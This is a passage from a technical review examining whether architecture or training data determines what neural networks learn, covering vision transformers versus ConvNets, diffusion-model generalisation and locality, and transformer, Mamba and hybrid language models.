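Removing only the patches does not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a small pixel transformer scored 86.4 per cent, compared with 83.7 for the same model with patches of two by two pixels. On ImageNet, at a much lower resolution than usual, the largest pixel transformer scored 76.9 per cent, compared with 75.6 for the largest model with patches. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that accuracy kept rising as patches shrank to single pixels, reaching 84.6 per cent on ImageNet with 50,176 pixels per photograph.

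But smaller patches require more computation. Going from patches of two by two pixels to single pixels quadruples the number of items, and because attention compares every pair, it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Going from patches of 16 by 16 to single pixels takes 65,536 times as many. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of items, which meant shrinking the picture along with the patches, the pixel version did worst. Their results are good evidence that a network can learn which pixels belong together, but not that learning this makes better use of computation than building it in. They describe patches as a useful way to trade accuracy for efficiency.

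### Convolutional networks at equal compute

The ResNets in the early comparisons date from 2015 and 2016. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network with an updated design, which competed well with the best hierarchical vision transformers of the time.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023) tested the belief that convolutional networks fall behind on very large datasets. They pretrained NFNets of different sizes on about 4 billion labelled photographs, using 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss followed a scaling law as compute grew, as it does for language models. After fine-tuning, the largest NFNet reached 90.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, or 90.4 with extra augmentation.

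| Network | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45 |

The last three are vision transformers that other teams trained on about 3 billion photographs. Smith and colleagues estimated these models' training times, and acknowledge that NFNets suit this chip and do less well on others. A difference of a few thousandths of a point would not matter, but a chip that favoured transformers might change the ranking.

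Nguyen and colleagues repeat the common view that built-in assumptions eventually limit how far convolutional networks can scale. The NFNets show no such limit up to this budget. Smith and colleagues present their result as support for Sutton's bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered much more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result supports the claim that general-purpose architectures catch up with convolutional networks, but not the stronger claim, usually drawn from the vision transformer, that they overtake them.

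### Knowledge that enters through training

Augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set, such as shifted, cropped or mirrored ones. Whoever chooses the alterations decides which differences the network should ignore. Mirroring is harmless for photographs of dogs but turns a letter b into a d. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) points out that augmentation can teach a network to ignore any change that a program can produce, whereas building this into the architecture takes a new design for each kind of change.

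Augmentation raised the plain networks' accuracy more than a huge increase in data did. Bachmann and colleagues pretrained one on 12 million photographs without augmentation, and it reached 69.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. With augmentation, the same design reached 91.5 per cent. It reached 75.4 per cent when trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures with augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues therefore call augmentation an "indirect inductive bias", and the success of their plain networks is only partly evidence for learning without prior knowledge.

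The effect is also visible inside networks. *SEIS* (2026) scores how far a network's layers follow a geometric change in the picture (equivariance) and how far they ignore it (invariance). Augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that, with limited augmentation, transformers learn to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size more efficiently than changes that distort angles. Their architecture therefore makes some geometric properties easier to learn than others, even though nobody designed it for images.

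Augmentation can close much of the gap between architectures. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) compares a ConvNeXt with a vision transformer at predicting, from a picture of a porous material, how easily fluid flows through it. Without augmentation, the transformer's mean squared error was 0.0054 and the ConvNeXt's was 0.0008. The transformer gained more from augmentation, and with the full set of rotations and reflections the ConvNeXt was only slightly ahead. Rotating the picture changes the correct answer, so the engineers also had to supply the rule for changing it.

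*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) varied augmentation and architecture together on CIFAR-10. Under every kind of augmentation, a ResNet beat a vision transformer, which beat a plain network. The choice of architecture mattered most when augmentation was poor, as we would expect if architecture and augmentation supply some of the same knowledge.

The rest of the training recipe matters too. Trained only on ImageNet, the same vision transformer design scored 77.9 per cent in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments. It scored 79.7 in Tolstikhin and colleagues' comparison, where it was trained with stronger safeguards against memorising, and 82.8 with the later recipe that Nguyen and colleagues used. Pretraining on ten times as many photographs had originally raised the score to 84.0, so better recipes produced most of the gain that had come from the additional 13 million photographs.

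So the crossover between 9 and 90 million photographs is not a fixed property of transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added no extra safeguards against overfitting in that experiment, so that they could compare the architectures themselves. A better training recipe would probably have moved the crossover to a smaller dataset, though a better convolutional network might have moved it to a larger one, since NFNet reached 86.5 per cent accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone.

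### Large image models since 2025

The best-known large image models of 2025 are transformers. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6.7 billion weights on 1.7 billion photographs without labels. Systems that used its representations, with its weights left fixed, outperformed specialised systems at finding and outlining objects. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 1 to 7 billion weights on 2 billion web photographs, also without labels. Performance at answering questions about pictures kept improving up to the largest model. When they trained the same design on ImageNet with 1, 2 and 3 billion weights, the additional weights brought no clear improvement, so more capacity helped only when the data were large and varied enough.

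Neither team trained a convolutional network of this size, so we can learn little from these results about whether transformers are the better choice. But Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller networks of both kinds to imitate their large one. The table compares three of them on pictures 512 pixels wide. ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions. The last column shows how well each network outlines everything in a scene.

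| Network | Weights | Billions of operations per picture | ImageNet, corrected labels | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | Outlining (ADE20k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 million | 81 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 79 | 88.0 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 51.8 |

At equal compute, the ConvNeXt is better at all three recognition tests and the transformer is better at outlining. At equal size, the transformer leads on everything except ImageNet-R, but it needs 2.7 times as many operations. The better representation depends on the task and on whether memory or computing time is scarce. The comparison may also favour transformers, because the network that all three imitated was a transformer.

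The choice of training photographs also builds in prior knowledge. Siméoni and colleagues selected their 1.7 billion photographs from about 17 billion Instagram pictures, balanced them across visual concepts, and added pictures resembling those in established datasets. In shorter test runs, a network trained on unselected pictures scored 70.1 per cent at identifying species, and one trained on the final mixture scored 87.0 per cent. The training objective also affects what a network represents. In long runs, recognition kept improving but outlining got worse, until the researchers added a term to the loss to prevent this.

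In specialised fields, convolutional networks often still outperform transformers. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that a ConvNeXt outperformed a vision transformer on chest X-rays, whether both were pretrained with DINOv3 or on ImageNet. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) found that a ConvNeXt pretrained on web photographs was better at detecting changes between satellite images than even transformers pretrained on satellite images.

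However, transformers sometimes need fewer examples than convolutional networks, as they did when *SpiderNets* (2025) fine-tuned both on a few hundred pictures to predict how much fear each picture arouses. All the networks had already been pretrained, and pretraining can supply the knowledge of images that the transformer's design lacks.

### Are the scaling exponents different?

There still seems to be no controlled comparison of the scaling exponents of large convolutional networks and transformers on images. Smith and colleagues plotted a scaling curve for NFNets but none for transformers trained on the same photographs. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses results from vision transformers, Mixers and ResNets trained on parts of JFT-300M, but its purpose is to test a formula for predicting performance. Bachmann and colleagues measured exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 for plain networks,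 but these describe errors on other tasks after pretraining, so they can't be compared with an exponent for the pretraining loss.

Scaling exponents depend heavily on whether performance is measured by training loss or error rate. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), two small convolutional designs had exponents of 0.84 and 0.30 for training loss, about five and three times their exponents for error rate. The two designs' exponents differed even though both are convolutional, so a difference in exponents need not come from the amount of built-in knowledge about images. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) recommends comparing the slopes of fitted curves at particular amounts of compute, because when a curve includes an irreducible error, the exponent alone does not determine which model gains more from extra compute.

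The best way to scale a single architecture can also differ between tasks. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) trained transformers to predict small images one pixel at a time. For a given amount of compute, completing images well required more training data than classifying them well.

The evidence is clearer for molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the scaling exponent for data rose from 0.31 to 0.75 as they built more symmetry into their models.

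## Image generators trained separately on similar data

Researchers can compare what two image generators have learned by giving both the same starting point and looking at the pictures they produce. This is more direct than comparing accuracy scores, which can't show whether two networks have learned the same thing. Betker, who trained many generators at OpenAI, reported that sufficiently large convolutional generators produce the same images as vision transformers trained on the same data. He concluded that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its architecture, its settings or its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights): "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." His post gives no measurements, but several research groups have published some.

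### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of these measurements concern diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to training pictures, ranging from a faint grain to so much that nothing of the picture remains. The network learns to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one, and the loss is the average squared error of the pixel values. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. If the program adds no further randomness, the same network always turns the same starting noise into the same picture.

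For any finite training set, the loss has a single best solution. A noisy picture x could have come from any training picture y, and the best estimate is an average of all of them, weighted by how likely each one is:

D(x) = Σ w(y) · y, with w(y) proportional to exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the noise level. Suppose the training set has two single-pixel pictures, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy value is 0.6. At σ = 1, the white picture gets a weight of 0.52 and the estimate is a mid-grey. At σ = 0.1, it gets a weight of 0.99995 and the estimate is almost pure white. As the noise falls, the average approaches a single training picture, so an ideal denoiser can only reproduce its training set.

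### Two networks with no training pictures in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets, convolutional networks that process a picture at several resolutions, on 80-by-80-pixel pictures of celebrities' faces (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). The two networks in each pair shared no training pictures. The researchers had also removed near-duplicates, and after training they gave both networks the same noise.

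With up to 100 training pictures each, the networks copied faces from their own training sets. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000, both networks produced nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any picture in either training set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pictures have the same pixel values apart from an overall scale. They compared the two networks' outputs with each other, and each output with the most similar picture in that network's training set. As the training sets grew, the outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to the closest training pictures. The result also held for photographs of bedrooms. With a smaller convolutional network and pictures 32 pixels wide, 20,000 photographs per network were enough.

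The agreement has limits. In one of their examples, the two networks' images began alike but diverged about halfway through and ended as different faces. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces also diverge when they clean up slightly noisy pictures. The networks therefore seem to agree more on overall composition than on fine detail.

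Much of the agreement doesn't require a deep network at all. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. They compared the results with a linear model that uses only the average face and the covariance, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Starting from very strong noise, the linear model produces

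picture ≈ μ + Σ^(1/2) · z

where μ is the average face, Σ is the covariance matrix and z is the starting noise, rescaled to have a variance of one. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same μ and Σ, so the linear model draws almost the same picture from either. The deep networks' pictures resembled it. When the researchers divided the faces so that the two sets differed in average or variance, the networks agreed much less.

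So networks trained on separate sets of pictures agree partly because the sets are statistically almost identical. Learning the same average and covariance is also much less than learning what produces a face. But the linear model doesn't explain everything, since deep networks differed from one another much more than it predicted.

### Different architectures on the same pictures

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing Betker's observation. It compares seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, including several U-Nets and a transformer, using 10,000 starting noises. Two pictures counted as a match if they scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure designed to detect copied images. Even the least similar pair of models matched on about 70 per cent of the noises. Changing the training procedure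 or the way of adding noise made little difference.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the models learned anything general. Zhang and colleagues also found close agreement when the training set was very small, because every model had memorised the same pictures. The agreement weakened on somewhat larger sets and returned once the models produced new pictures.

Architecture mattered more when the models had to fill in a missing part of a picture. U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets, and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two kinds dropped markedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the task feeds the networks inputs unlike any they were trained on. If so, two architectures that agree on familiar inputs can still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

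GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of generator that turn a short list of random numbers into a picture, showed no such agreement. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that these models had failed to capture the data distribution. Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Nothing in these designs determines which random numbers produce which picture, so two models could produce the same range of pictures from different starting numbers. A diffusion model's starting noise is laid out on the same pixel grid as the final picture, which removes most of this freedom.

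Betker also wrote that autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, produce the same images as diffusion models. These generators make a long series of random choices and have no starting noise to share with a diffusion model, so the claim can be true only of the general range of pictures they produce, not of individual pictures.

### What the dataset alone would produce

The experiments support much of Betker's observation, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If only the dataset and the loss mattered, every network would learn the ideal denoiser and only reproduce its training images. When a network generates a new face, it departs from the ideal denoiser in a way determined by something besides the dataset and the loss. If two networks depart from it in the same way, they probably share an inductive bias.

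That preference may or may not suit the data, since two networks that agree can be wrong in the same way. To check, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used artificial images for which they knew how well the best possible denoiser would perform.

The first kind had smooth regions separated by smooth outlines. When the noise level σ is low, the lowest possible error for these pictures is proportional to σ^(2α/(α+1)), where α measures the smoothness. For α = 4, halving the noise level divides this error by about three. U-Nets trained on 100,000 such pictures came close to the best possible rate. The networks removed noise by keeping wave-like patterns that followed the outlines or filled the smooth regions, and suppressing everything else. Mathematicians had already shown that patterns of this type are nearly ideal for such pictures.

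The second kind of picture showed a single disc and varied in only five ways: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only five patterns, and halving the noise level divides its error by four. The U-Net kept patterns that closely matched these five, but it also kept extra wave-like ones that let noise through, and its error fell more slowly.

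Kadkhodaie and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of 100,000 face images, using the same rearrangement for every image. As in the image-recognition tests, this destroyed no information, but the U-Net did much worse. Its inductive bias suits photographs, and training on 100,000 shuffled faces was not enough to overcome it. By the definition given earlier, its representation was close to optimal for the smooth pictures and clearly worse than optimal for the discs and shuffled faces.

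### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out to calculate what a convolutional generator will draw. They assume that it has two properties. One is locality, meaning that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it. The other is equivariance, meaning here that the network applies the same rule at every position. They then derive the best denoiser with these properties. It is again a weighted average, but of patches:

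new pixel = Σ w(p) · (central pixel of p), with w(p) proportional to exp(−‖q − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here q is the noisy patch around the pixel, and the sum runs over the patches p at every position in every training picture. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training pictures. Adding locality lets different parts of a picture converge to patches from different training pictures, forming a new mosaic.

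In the simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white picture, and an ideal denoiser can produce only those two. A denoiser that works on patches of three by three pixels can produce any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. This allows stripes two pixels wide, because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three match. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with their size.

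The formula doesn't specify the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli took it from the trained networks, where it shrinks as the noise falls. They then gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The table shows the median r², which is 1 when the formula predicts every pixel perfectly.

| Training pictures | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
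| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Celebrities' faces | 0.96 | 0.90 (patches from the same position only) |

The formula also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generating an image, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing coordinates the number of legs across the whole image.

The faces are a counterexample to Betker's conclusion. The ResNet and the U-Net were trained on the same dataset, but they generated different faces from the same noise, and the U-Net's were better structured. Each pixel in the ResNet's output could depend on at most a 17-by-17 region of the 32-by-32 image. The U-Net could use the whole image and each pixel's position, which helps when eyes and mouths always appear in similar places. However, both networks were small, and Betker's claim is about models with "enough weights and training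 time".

Locality could also explain why networks trained on separate sets of pictures agree. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to pictures whose pixels take one of K values. There are K^(H·W) possible pictures of H by W pixels, but only K^(w²) possible square patches w pixels wide. For black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible pictures but only 512 possible three-by-three patches. No dataset can contain every possible picture, but even a modest one can contain most of the common patches, so two separate collections of faces may supply nearly the same patches.

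### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality, which this theory attributes to the network, is a property of the data. In photographs, nearby pixels are usually more informative about a given pixel than distant ones. The best linear denoiser also relies mostly on nearby pixels, even though it has no convolutions. On specialised datasets, where pixels are related in other ways, it relies on a very different pattern of pixels. The researchers used the correlations between pixels to build a formula that predicted a deep network's behaviour better than earlier formulas did. They conclude that the architecture's main role is to pick up the locality in the data.

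This moves some of the explanation back to the dataset, as Betker would expect, but a preference is still needed. A linear denoiser is so restricted that it can't memorise individual pictures, whatever the data. The data determine which pixels it uses only because this restriction rules out copying. The results on shuffled faces are also hard to explain by the data alone. Shuffling moves the correlations between pixels without weakening them, so the best linear denoiser would do just as well as before, but the U-Net did much worse.

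Transformers provide another test, because they have much less locality built in. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a U-Net with a pixel transformer that used the same amount of compute. The transformer showed none of the wave-like patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had found in U-Nets. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training pictures, it had a smaller gap than the U-Net between performance on training pictures and performance on new ones. With 100,000, both gaps were small. A network can therefore generalise without the U-Net's bias towards these patterns.

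The transformers also learned locality, with attention concentrating more on nearby pixels as the number of training pictures rose from 10 to 100,000. An and colleagues then imposed locality by restricting the first six of twelve attention layers to windows 3 to 13 pixels wide. This narrowed the gap on all six datasets they tried. With 10,000 training pictures, the restriction improved the quality of the generated pictures, but with 100,000, quality stayed about the same or became slightly worse. Image recognition showed a similar pattern.

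Kamb and Ganguli also applied their formula to a U-Net with added attention layers. The median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic of patches that the formula predicted into a coherent object, but the theory doesn't yet explain how.

### The role of training time

A network large enough to memorise its training set doesn't do so immediately. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. With a network of 4 million weights, good pictures appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training picture, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 3 million for 10,000. A larger dataset therefore gives engineers a longer period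 in which they can stop training and get a generator that makes good new pictures.

Memorisation still took longer with a larger dataset when every training step used all the pictures, so the delay can't be explained just by the network meeting each picture less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the ideal denoiser. Part of the denoiser is smooth and nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the rest is sharp detail that depends on the particular training pictures. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent the sharp detail and never memorises the pictures, however long it trains.

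Betker expects networks to converge after very long training. Networks large enough to memorise their dataset do converge, but on copies of the training images. Whether they reach the kind of agreement that interests him therefore depends on when training stops.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the training time before memorisation begins is proportional to the size of the dataset. Among U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million weights, larger networks began to memorise sooner but produced better pictures before that point. Using fewer pictures in each training step, or making larger adjustments to the weights, also improved the best quality. Optimiser choices therefore affect what a generator produces, at least at this scale.

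Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big generators rarely copy their training data because engineers stop training long before memorisation would begin. They think the more pressing question is what the networks learn before then. They didn't vary the architecture, because a fair comparison is difficult. *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (2026) mathematically separates the effects of architecture and early stopping in a simplified network. Part of the network's departure from the ideal denoiser comes from the limits of its architecture and remains however long training continues. The rest comes from stopping early and would vanish with unlimited training.

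No experiment has measured how much each influence contributes in a large commercial generator. Betker also applied his conclusion to chatbots such as ChatGPT, but these learn from text, so that claim needs separate evidence.

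## Language models: the effect of the architecture and of the text

Testing Betker's claim on text differs from testing it on images, because none of the leading architectures has grammar rules built in. They all have weak inductive biases and differ mainly in how they use earlier text. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or part of a word) and can use any of them. A recurrent network processes tokens in order and keeps only a fixed-size summary, which it updates after each token.

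### Size, shape and early comparisons

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages. The loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5 per cent. The network's shape mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. At that exponent, adding about 50 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by 3 per cent.

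These models were all transformers, so the result is little evidence about other architectures. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text and found that they predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens because they were worse at using distant text.

Tay and colleagues trained more than 100 models with ten architectures. The plain transformer gained most from extra compute, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute. Enlarging it from the "base" to the "large" size improved a measure based on pretraining loss by only 2.7 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the transformer.

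They also fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tests. The three models below had the same pretraining loss but very different scores. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of tests, and SQuAD consists of questions about passages.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.7 billion | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
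| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers, and the Mixer reads its input without attention. Tay and colleagues suggest that many of the tests require a model to relate different parts of its input, which designs such as convolutions are poorly suited to do.

Gwern (2022) predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the choice between attention, convolutions and plain networks "all washes out at scale". In a later note, Gwern calls this still plausible but concedes that plain networks have remained clearly inferior and that nobody uses them in practice.

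### One curve for each dataset

The most direct test of Betker's idea on text is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared models using loss-to-loss curves. To draw one, a researcher saves copies of a model at many points in its training, called checkpoints, and measures the loss of each on two different sets of text. Each checkpoint becomes a point on a graph, with one loss on each axis. The points lie close to a curve of the form

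L₂ ≈ K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that this kind of model could reach on each set after training on its particular data, and K and κ are constants that the researcher fits. The second set can be a test, in which case L₂ measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers.

The curve doesn't show how much compute a model needed to reach a given point. If a new architecture's checkpoints lie on the old curve, the architecture can affect only how quickly a model moves along it. If they lie on a different curve, models with the new architecture have a different loss on the test than old models with the same loss on ordinary text.

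Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama and Mamba models with up to about 420 million parameters. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, as recurrent networks do. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (a broader sample of the web) or a version of the Pile (a mixture of web pages, academic papers, code and other text). They also varied the models' depth and width, the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the length of text a model sees at once, and the optimiser settings. Including published models with up to 20 billion parameters, they tested more than 6,000 checkpoints on nine sets of questions.

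The area between the old and new curves, over a range of 2 bits per byte of text, measures how far each change moved the curve. Changing the training text gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, model size, optimiser settings or length of text gave 0.02, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01. Dividing these areas by the width of the range gives an average gap between curves of 0.11 bits per byte for a change of text and 0.01 for a change of architecture.

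The pattern also appears in individual models. Those in the table below had all been trained on about 8 billion tokens. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and the last column gives the average loss on five tests, including MMLU.

| Training text | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on MMLU | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
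| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 are almost equally good at predicting FineWeb-Edu, but the Pile models have a clearly lower loss on the correct MMLU answers. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text give similar results, but the average partly hides their differences. On a set of easy science questions, the Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.73 and the matching Mamba had a loss of 5.27.

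Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise engineers to choose the text for the abilities they want and the architecture for efficiency. They also think other architectures are unlikely to change the curves much. But in the table of fine-tuned models above, a Mixer scored far worse than a transformer with the same pretraining loss, which is a reason to doubt this. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because only one of them tested fine-tuned models. Still, engineers adopted both Llama and Mamba because they work well on language, so the agreement between them may not extend to designs that work badly.

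### Why equal curves do not prove equal representations

Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures trained on the same data "may implicitly learn highly similar representations", but leave the question open. They compared losses, not internal activations.

A loss is an average, so models that behave differently can have the same loss. Suppose a test has two questions. One model has a loss of 1 on the first and 3 on the second, while another has 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Both average 2, so they occupy the same point on the graph. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies only to models that always give the same probabilities, which is a much stronger condition than lying on the same curve.

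The choice of tests also matters, because the nine sets consist mostly of short questions, which a fixed-size summary can easily hold. The same kinds of models differ greatly on longer texts.

### Copying with a fixed memory

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a model with a fixed-size memory can't reliably copy a string that contains more information than the memory can hold. Everything the model writes after reading the string depends on the state of its memory. If the memory has M possible states, the model can reproduce at most M different strings. There are Dᴸ strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D, so the probability of copying a random one correctly is at most

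M / Dᴸ

A memory of one byte has 256 possible states, so a model with this memory can copy at most half of the 512 strings of nine binary digits, however much data it is trained on. Each additional digit halves this proportion.

A transformer avoids the limit because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and writes the token that followed them. It fails only if the same sequence of tokens occurs twice. Trained transformers seem to use a similar method. Repeated sequences of up to four tokens barely affected how well one copied random strings, but its accuracy began to fall when the repeated sequences were five tokens or longer.

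In practice, a recurrent model's memory is large. A memory of a thousand 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the proof only rules out copying quite long strings. But a model may not learn to use all of its memory. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, the best transformer copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly, while the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero on strings not much longer than 50.

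They then tested published models from two families, Pythia (transformers) and Mamba, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Mamba models usually had a slightly lower loss than Pythia models of the same size. Each model read an invented phone book and had to give the number for one name. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). Mamba was also much worse at copying ordinary text. Shuffling the words, which makes text harder to compress, worsened Mamba's copying more than Pythia's.

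Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared published Pythia and Mamba models trained on the Pile, among others. So these two architectures can have nearly the same loss-to-loss curve and still differ greatly in what they can retrieve from a long text.

The order of the input also matters. In another experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to find a short sequence in a longer string and write what followed it. When the short sequence came after the string, recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they did perfectly, even better than some transformers, because they could store the sequence and ignore everything that didn't match. By the definition given earlier, a summary that contains only the match is a sufficient representation if the short sequence is known in advance, but a sufficient representation has to keep the whole string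 if the sequence comes last.

### Hybrid designs in 2025 and 2026

Newer recurrent designs compete well with transformers on loss. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute. The original LSTM needed many times more compute than a transformer to reach the same loss, so its weakness came from its design rather than from recurrence itself.

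Hybrids combine recurrent layers, which need little compute on long texts, with some attention layers, which can access earlier text directly. Recent examples include Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear from 2025 and Qwen 3.5 from 2026. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid with a transformer called Olmo 3. Both have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same procedure. In the hybrid, three of every four layers are recurrent and use a design called Gated DeltaNet.

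Each of these layers stores its summary as a table of numbers, S. For each new token, the layer computes a key k (a vector of length 1), a value v, and two numbers α and β between 0 and 1. It then updates the table:

S_new = α · S_old · (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

Multiplying by α makes old contents fade. The expression in brackets changes what the table holds under the key k, and the last term adds the new value there. For example, say one row of the table holds two numbers, (a, b), and the key is (1, −1)/√2. If α and β are close to 1 and v is zero, the update swaps the numbers, giving (b, a). Without the factor 2, the strongest update would replace both numbers with their average, and their order would be lost. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the version without the factor 2.

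Merrill and colleagues tested small models on short programs. In the first task, a program repeatedly updated several variables and the model had to predict a final value. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates increased, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. In the second task, the model had to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The transformer and the hybrid did this almost perfectly, but the recurrent network's accuracy fell to 68 per cent on lists of 128 entries, where guessing would give 50. In the third task, the model had to follow the updates and use the result to look up an entry. Only the hybrid stayed nearly perfect, and without the factor 2 its accuracy fell to 57 per cent on the hardest version.

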